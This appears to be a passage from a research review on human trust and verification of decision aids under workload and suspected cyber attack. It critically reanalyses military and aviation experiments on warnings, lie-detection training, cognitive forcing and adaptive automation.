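Fields measured trust by whether operators contacted the AWACS crew, which this report counts as verification. He found no significant effect of the false labels on contact and concluded that a perceived attack had no effect on trusting behaviour. His analysis cannot support that conclusion because the estimate is too imprecise. The estimated effect, in log odds, is −9.5 with a standard error of 42. The 95% confidence interval is therefore about 165 units wide, and a change of just 3 units multiplies the odds by 20. An estimate usually becomes this unstable when everyone in one group makes the same choice, and the test can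 then miss even a very large effect.

The comparison group had also read about possible attacks and received the same threat message, so the experiment could only show whether false labels made people check more than the warning alone did. Daly compared warned and unwarned people, which may be why he found that a suspected attack had a large effect on both trust and use.

The remarks that Daly later drew on are more informative. Operators said they had been too busy to contact the AWACS crew or had forgotten that they could. A low rate of verification could therefore reflect lack of time or forgetting instead of trust. But the remarks came from informal conversations, and Fields did not count how many people made them.

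### Confidence after an attack

In a second experiment, Fields reduced the work and changed the measure. Thirty-eight Air Force officers controlled fixed missile sites and dealt with 23 aircraft instead of 48. He introduced two assistants as the network's attacker and defender, but they then went to the next room and did nothing. Nearly all the officers later said they had believed the two were at work. For some of the officers, the system falsely labelled four friendly aircraft as hostile. Officers could not verify a label, but they had to rate their confidence in it from 1 to 5 before firing.

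The false labels again made no significant difference (standardised coefficient 0.007, p = 0.965). This estimate is much more stable than the first, but the sample is small. The published figures are consistent with a difference of up to about two-thirds of a standard deviation in either direction.

The scoring also made confidence a poor measure of doubt. Officers gained points if they were right and lost points if they were wrong, and a higher confidence rating raised the stakes. If the gains and losses were equal, then

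expected points = rating × (2p − 1)

where p is the officer's estimate of the chance that the aircraft really is hostile. The best rating is 5 whenever p is above 0.5. An officer whose belief in the labels fell from 99% to 75% would still do best to enter 5, and the data would show no loss of trust. Fields noticed that the ratings clustered near the top and attributed this to people maximising their scores.

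Officers who heard that the defender was 97% effective unexpectedly rated their confidence lower than those who heard it was 57% effective, though the difference may be due to chance (p = 0.077). Fields suggests that people who expected good protection felt more let down when the system deceived them. However, half of the officers who heard 97% were in the condition without false labels, so if he is right, the lower confidence should appear mainly in the other half. He does not report that comparison.

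Fields expected an attack to matter partly because Bisantz, Llinas, Seong and colleagues, in their framework for studying trust in military decision aids, had named the threat of attack as one of the most significant influences on decisions. Neither of his experiments separates that threat from ordinary unreliability. People might react differently to the same four wrong labels if they blamed a software fault, because they would have no reason to expect the next error at the worst moment.

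### Tools that flag deception

A tool that flags suspicious messages could spare the director some of the work of comparing them. As with alarms, though, most of its flags will be wrong if deceptive messages are rare enough. In the invented example below, 20 of 1,000 messages are deceptive, and the tool flags 80% of the deceptive messages and 10% of the honest ones.

| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
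| Deceptive (20) | 16 | 4 |
| Honest (980) | 98 | 882 |

Only 16 of the 114 flags (14%) are correct, although the tool is good by the usual standards. Its d′ of 2.12 is about ten times that of the average unaided judge of lies. To make half of its flags correct without catching fewer deceptive messages, its designer would have to cut the false-alarm rate from 10% to 1.6%.

A flag that is usually wrong can still be useful. It raises the chance that a message is deceptive from 2% to 14%, while the absence of a flag lowers it to about 0.5%. Under the assumptions of the earlier checking example, a flagged message is worth checking at low load, where the threshold was 7.5%, but not at high load, where it was 25%. At either load, the director should not reject a message only because the tool flagged it, unless rejecting an honest message does very little harm, because rejecting every flagged message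 would discard about six honest ones for each deceptive one.

These calculations assume that the tool works as well on new deceptions as on those in its tests. An opponent who knows about the tool has a reason to avoid whatever it detects, so its hit rate may fall in use while the false alarms continue.

People can also make a tool's judgements worse by overruling them. In *How humans impair automated deception detection performance*, Kleinberg and Verschuere had a machine-learning model classify truthful and deceptive statements about people's plans. The model alone was right 69% of the time. When human judges saw its verdict and could overrule it, accuracy fell to about chance. When they could only adjust the verdict within limits, they did not improve on the model. Kleinberg and Verschuere suggest that truth bias could explain the drop in accuracy.

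The judges who could overrule the model relied on it too little to maximize their expected accuracy. If a heavier task load made such judges less willing to overrule a tool, their accuracy would improve. If the tool did worse than its users, overruling it less often would make them less accurate.

General-purpose language models may be poor tools for flagging false messages, at least without special preparation. *Generative AI Are More Truth-Biased Than Humans* compared people with language models on nearly 1,000 judgements of whether a message was true. People judged 59% to 64% of messages true, while the models judged 67% to 99% true, depending on the prompt. If half of the messages were lies, a tool that called 99% of them true could catch at most 2% of the lies. GPT-4 also did not suspect deception unless someone asked it about truthfulness. GPT-4 dates from 2023, so the percentages may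 not hold for current models.

### Attack, load and an aid together

None of the experiments described here varied task load while people used an aid whose data an opponent had supposedly falsified. Daly varied load but gave people sound advice. Autrey and Fields used false data but did not vary load within an experiment. Fields's second experiment was easier than his first, but he also changed the participants, the weapons, the number of false labels and the measure of trust, so we cannot isolate the effect of load by comparing the two.

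Like experiments on aids that rarely fail, such an experiment needs many participants if each encounters only one false entry. Giving each participant many false entries would reduce the number needed, but it would also teach them to expect falsification.

Cyber defence is one field where the three conditions occur together. *Platform Environment and Cognitive Load as a Cognitive Vulnerability* (Conklin, Gao and North, 2026) describes a submarine technician who tracks nearby vessels and helps to plan weapon use. In the paper's concept, the same technician also watches security alerts from a network of nearly a thousand devices. A sign of a real intrusion may appear in the same list as a notice about outdated printer software. Some alerts never clear because they result from how the system was installed, and the technician learns to ignore them.

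This resembles the base-rate example. Conklin and colleagues cite a 2023 industry report in which security teams received an average of 4,484 alerts a day, could not deal with 67% of them and considered 83% false. They say it is rational for someone with that history to treat the display as noise, but that doing so is catastrophic during a real attack. They also argue that an intrusion would do the most damage during the submarine's busiest moments, such as a shallow passage through crowded water.

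The proposed system would estimate the technician's load from the submarine's depth, the number of nearby vessels and its recent manoeuvres. It would separately use the network's outside connections to estimate exposure to attack. High load would raise the threshold for showing minor alerts, and high exposure would lower it. During a routine communications period, when load is low and exposure is high, the technician would see more alerts. When the submarine is escaping a torpedo and has no outside connection, the system would hold back minor alerts.

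An opponent might try to manipulate the load estimate. Conklin and colleagues exclude some signals from it partly for this reason, including how often the display changes and the number of alerts unrelated to cyber security. But elsewhere they list "the alert volume itself" among the data the system would use to estimate the technician's capacity. If that volume included alerts an intruder could trigger, the intruder could make the technician appear overloaded, which would raise the threshold for showing some alerts.

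The exposure estimate could also miss an earlier intrusion. It is lower when a submarine has no outside connections, but Fields describes malicious software that lies dormant in a system until a particular action activates it. Software planted during an earlier connection could therefore take effect when the system rates exposure as low and load as high.

Conklin and colleagues present a design but no experiment. Their central claim, which they describe as a hypothesis, is that data about the environment can predict when people get worse at reviewing alerts. Testing it would show whether the system can recognise an overloaded technician. Testing whether the filter helps technicians catch more attacks would also require showing people false data at different loads, with and without the filter.

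## Measures that keep checking possible under load

The filter that Conklin and colleagues propose would give a busy technician fewer alerts to check. Other measures make a check quicker, make it more likely to succeed, or change what people believe about the aid. The checking rule indicates roughly how much each must achieve. In the invented high-load example, a check saves the weapons director 0.6 on average, but its cost is 1.0. Checking becomes worthwhile if its cost falls below 0.6, if its chance of correcting an error rises from 40% to more than 67%, or if more than 25% of the advice is wrong. A warning can raise her estimate of how much of the advice is wrong, but it does not make checking easier.

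| Measure | What it changes | Load in the main experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Showing the aid's reasoning | Cost of a check | Long and short deadlines; a busy simulated cockpit |
| Answering before seeing the advice | Chance that a check succeeds | With and without timers |
| Training in spotting lies | Chance that a check succeeds | Classroom only |
| Warnings | Belief about the aid or source | Low and high load, but with sound advice |
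| Letting people see the aid fail | Belief about the aid | One constant load |
| Fewer tasks or objects | Cost and chance of success | Low and high load |
| Automation that adapts to workload | Cost and chance of success | A busy simulated cockpit, with no quiet comparison |

### Showing the aid's reasoning

Showing the aid's reasoning beside each recommendation would have saved Daly's participants a click, but they would still have needed time to read it. The time needed for reading may be why greater transparency did not reduce the harm done by a 12-second deadline in Tatasciore and Loft's experiment.

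Vogl, Atchley and colleagues (2025), in *Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation*, tested another kind of transparency on 24 US Army aviators with an average of 2,590 flight hours. The aviators worked on the MATB with adaptive automation, which takes over tasks when a person's workload is high and returns them when it is low. A computer model estimated workload from the tasks in progress and could also predict it five seconds ahead, because the researchers had scripted the scenario. When the estimate crossed an upper limit, the system chose the task whose automation should reduce workload the most.

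Each aviator completed four ten-minute blocks. In two of them, a side panel showed the estimated workload and its limits, and let the aviator adjust some of the system's decision rules. In the other two, the aviator saw only the automation switches. The handover also varied. In voluntary blocks, a switch changed colour to suggest a handover, and the aviator decided whether to make it. In forced blocks, the system made the handover itself and the aviator could not reverse it.

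Vogl and colleagues conclude that the panel raised workload, based on a combined analysis of ten measures (p = 0.002). They recommend hiding such information during demanding phases of flight. Their own averages cast doubt on this conclusion:

| | No panel, forced | No panel, voluntary | Panel, forced | Panel, voluntary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NASA-TLX workload (0–100) | 61.1 | 61.8 | 62.2 | 59.9 |
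| Workload rated during the task (1–10) | 5.4 | 5.0 | 5.5 | 5.2 |
| Multitasking efficiency | 0.62 | 0.64 | 0.76 | 0.83 |
| Score for monitoring warning lights | 63.8 | 66.6 | 67.6 | 67.3 |
| Score for predicting what would happen next (0–1) | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.72 | 0.54 |

The panel made almost no difference to how hard the aviators felt they were working. When each measure was tested separately, only multitasking efficiency and the monitoring score differed reliably, and both were better with the panel visible. The researchers had put a minus sign in front of these scores so that higher meant more workload, but they then seem to have read higher as better. The table above removes the minus signs. The report also describes prediction as better without the panel, although the average scores were better with it. Unless the published averages are mislabeled, this experiment suggests that the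 panel helped.

The panel showed why the system proposed to take over a task, not whether the system was doing the task correctly, so the panel could not make errors in the automation's work much easier to spot. An aid that displays a confidence level for each recommendation could help more with checking, because a busy person could review only the low-confidence ones. This would work only if confidence tended to be lower when the aid was wrong. An aid that has received false data may give a wrong recommendation with high confidence.

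### Answering before seeing the advice

Cognitive forcing requires people to think about a case before they can accept an aid's answer. A common version makes them give their own answer first, so they have something to compare the advice with. This also adds work, so it is important to know whether cognitive forcing still helps under load.

In the second experiment by Swaroop and colleagues, people with timers on the screen followed less of the bad advice when they had to answer before seeing it. But they also worked more slowly, and their average score per puzzle was barely higher. At those speeds and scores, they would earn about 17 points in 20 minutes, compared with 22 if they didn't have to answer first. People without timers would earn about 12 points either way.

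The requirement therefore barely reduced people's output when they had time, but cut it by nearly a quarter when they were hurried. That loss could be acceptable where following bad advice does serious harm. A designer could also limit it by asking for a first answer only when the stakes are high, such as when a recommendation could leave a base undefended.

Requiring people to answer before they see the advice may work differently when the load comes from a second task rather than a timer. A director handling other aircraft might enter a quick guess just to see the recommendation, and a guess gives her little to check it against. She might also lack the information for a good answer. Zhang and colleagues always had participants answer before they saw the advice, but the participants still did worse than the aid alone on the decisions that took the most mental effort. A deadline can also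 make people stick to their first answer when the aid is right, so the measure could replace some over-reliance with under-reliance.

### Warnings and experience of failure

A warning can make people more suspicious without making them better at telling which information is false. *Group Performance in Military Scenarios Under Deceptive Conditions* (Hass, 2004) gives a fuller account of a team experiment that Hass later published with Biros and colleagues. Each team of three Air Force cadets searched a 36-square grid for three enemy camps, then chose squares to strike. In most teams, one cadet had secret orders to protect the camps by misleading the others. A second cadet read a warning that teammates might supply false information, and the third did not.

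The deception worked, as the 28 teams with a deceiver scored 0.20 on average, compared with 0.87 for five teams without one. Afterwards, the cadets rated how truthful each team member had been. The table compares the 28 warned cadets with their 28 unwarned teammates.

| | Warned | Not warned |
|---|---|---|
| Singled out the deceiver | 9 | 5 |
| Singled out the honest teammate | 7 | 1 |
| Distrusted both teammates equally | 4 | 0 |
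| Noticed no deception | 8 | 22 |

The warning greatly reduced the number of cadets who noticed nothing. But of the 16 warned cadets who singled out one teammate, only 9 chose the deceiver, and guessing between their two teammates would have produced about 8 correct choices. The rise from 5 to 9 correct identifications could easily be due to chance (p ≈ 0.36 by Fisher's exact test, treating teammates as independent). The clearest effect was therefore a shift in response bias. A person who suspects the wrong colleague may throw away good information.

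The warning did not make the task seem much harder. Warned cadets rated its difficulty at 3.47 on a seven-point scale, compared with 3.35 for unwarned cadets (p = 0.75). But Hass did not vary the load, and the cadets had only one game to attend to.

Warnings may have less effect on busy people. Daly's warning seemed to reduce acceptance less at high load, though his experiment was too small to establish this. Some of Fields's AWACS operators said they had forgotten they could ask another crew. A warning might work better if it also reminded people of a specific check they could make, but neither experiment tested this.

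Biros and colleagues compared warnings with training in a field experiment on detecting manipulated data. Traditional classroom training had no effect, but warnings of possible poor data quality led people to find more of the false data. Adding training just before the task improved detection further, but it also produced more false alarms, so it is hard to tell how much of the improvement was in sensitivity.

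Letting people see the aid fail may change their behaviour for longer than telling them that it can fail. In the life-support experiment by Manzey and colleagues, students who had seen an early failure kept checking more thoroughly even after their trust had recovered. An instructor could stage such a failure during training. People might then check a good aid too often, as some of Sanchez's participants probably did after a first error. The students worked at one level of load throughout, so their extra checking might not continue under a heavier load.

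### Training people to spot lies

In Dziubinski (2003), *Deception Detection in a Computer-Mediated Environment*, people who had taken a course on deception judged messages more accurately than people who had not. The participants, mostly new US Air Force communications officers, judged recorded interviews and written exchanges in tests that each contained three honest and three deceptive examples. One group attended a 50-minute overview of deception and, two weeks later, a 50-minute lesson on its signs. The other group took the same tests without the lessons.

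| | People | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained | 89 | 51% | 61% |
| Untrained | 28 | 47% | 49% |

The two groups differed clearly on the later test (p < 0.001), but their gains did not differ significantly. The trained group gained about 7 points more than the other group, with a 95% interval, calculated from the published statistics, of roughly 3 points less to 18 points more. Each test had six examples, so the trained group's gain was little more than half an extra correct answer per person.

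Dziubinski does not report accuracy separately for honest and deceptive examples, but since half of the examples were deceptive, greater suspicion alone could hardly have raised accuracy from 51% to 61%. If the gain is real, trained participants were probably better at telling deceptive examples from honest ones. All participants learned which of their answers were right, so the untrained group may have improved through feedback, which would make the training look less useful than it was.

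Nevertheless, police training in lie detection has generally made trainees too ready to see lies, according to Blair (2006) in *From the Field*. His results suggest that telling trainees about response bias can reduce or remove this effect. This is easy to add to a course and takes no time on the job.

Trainees might also need to know which channel to use when they question someone. Dziubinski's participants were right about 69% of the examples in video, 62% in audio and 50% in text, but the examples differed between media and some may have been easier than others. In Hass's game, by contrast, cadets who communicated by text singled out the deceiver more often than those who met face to face (9 of 28 compared with 5 of 28), and they were also more suspicious in general. The director therefore has no firm reason to prefer a video call to a text message, and she would have to look away from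 the aircraft during a video call.

No one in Dziubinski's classroom had a second task. A trained observer who has to remember a list of cues while doing another task might miss the message itself. Autrey suspected a similar problem when her training failed to help busy air defence students, but she did not measure their workload.

### Reducing the load

Taking other work away from people should make checks require less effort and succeed more often. Parasuraman and colleagues found that people were much better at catching the automation's failures when watching the gauges was their only task. Limiting the number of objects per person may have a similar effect, but Daly's experiment cannot show this because none of its advice was corrupted.

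An organisation can also reduce each person's load by adding staff. In the invented example, the best policy at high load is to accept the advice unchecked, and the average loss is 1.5 per recommendation. At low load, the best policy is to check the advice, and the average loss is 0.9. If adding a second director halves the work and brings both down to the low load, they save 60 over 100 recommendations, equal to the loss from six uncorrected errors. The second director is worth adding if the extra cost is less than this saving. The calculation assumes they can divide the aircraft cleanly. If they have to keep consulting each other, some of the load returns, and each may assume the other has checked a doubtful recommendation.

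Adaptive automation tries to reduce load only when a person needs relief. The Army experiment by Vogl and colleagues cannot show how well this works, because every block included the automation and every block was busy. The automation was also in use for only about 6% to 15% of the time on average. The experiment does provide some evidence on who should control the handover:

| Average over blocks with and without the panel | Forced | Voluntary |
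|---|---|---|
| Communications score | 44 | 69 |
| Score for understanding the situation (0–1) | 0.64 | 0.84 |
| Score for noticing its current state (0–1) | 0.64 | 0.56 |
| Looking at the fuel task while automated | 26% | 13% |

Vogl and colleagues conclude that voluntary handovers made reliance better calibrated, because aviators spent less time watching tasks that the automation had taken over. After correction for multiple comparisons, the difference in watching time was significant only for the fuel task (p = 0.049). Neither trust ratings nor overall use of the automation differed reliably between the two kinds of handover.

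The aviators watched the automation less after voluntary handovers, but their trust may not have been better calibrated. The automation's target score was 80% on most tasks in every block, so it deserved no more trust after a voluntary handover than after a forced one. The aviators may have watched it too much in the forced blocks or too little in the voluntary ones. To find out which, the researchers would have had to compare how many of its errors the aviators caught in each. In the voluntary blocks, the aviators may also have chosen to hand over tasks when those tasks needed little attention. After a forced handover, they may have had to look at the task to find out whether they or the automation controlled it.

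The better understanding after voluntary handovers has a similar explanation. One question was which tasks had been automated, which is easier to answer for someone who operated the switches. The higher communications score is stronger evidence for voluntary control because it measures how well the work got done.

A voluntary handover requires the person to notice a suggestion and decide what to do, and someone who is badly overloaded may do neither. Vogl and colleagues describe Casner and Schooler's argument that forced takeovers can be a vital safeguard when a pilot is incapacitated or slow to respond. They recommend voluntary handovers as the default and forced ones for emergencies, with a clear explanation and a quick way for the pilot to take back control.

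Automation can also return a task to a person from time to time to keep them in practice. The 1992 experiment by Parasuraman and colleagues suggests this may help, since people with constant automation detected more faults once it had shut down. The experiment ended with the automation still off, so it does not show whether they would have kept watching more closely after it came back on.

Returning a task to a person also adds to their load. The Army system avoids overloading people by returning tasks only when its estimate of their workload is low. But they would then practice in quiet periods and still have to catch the automation's failures in busy ones.
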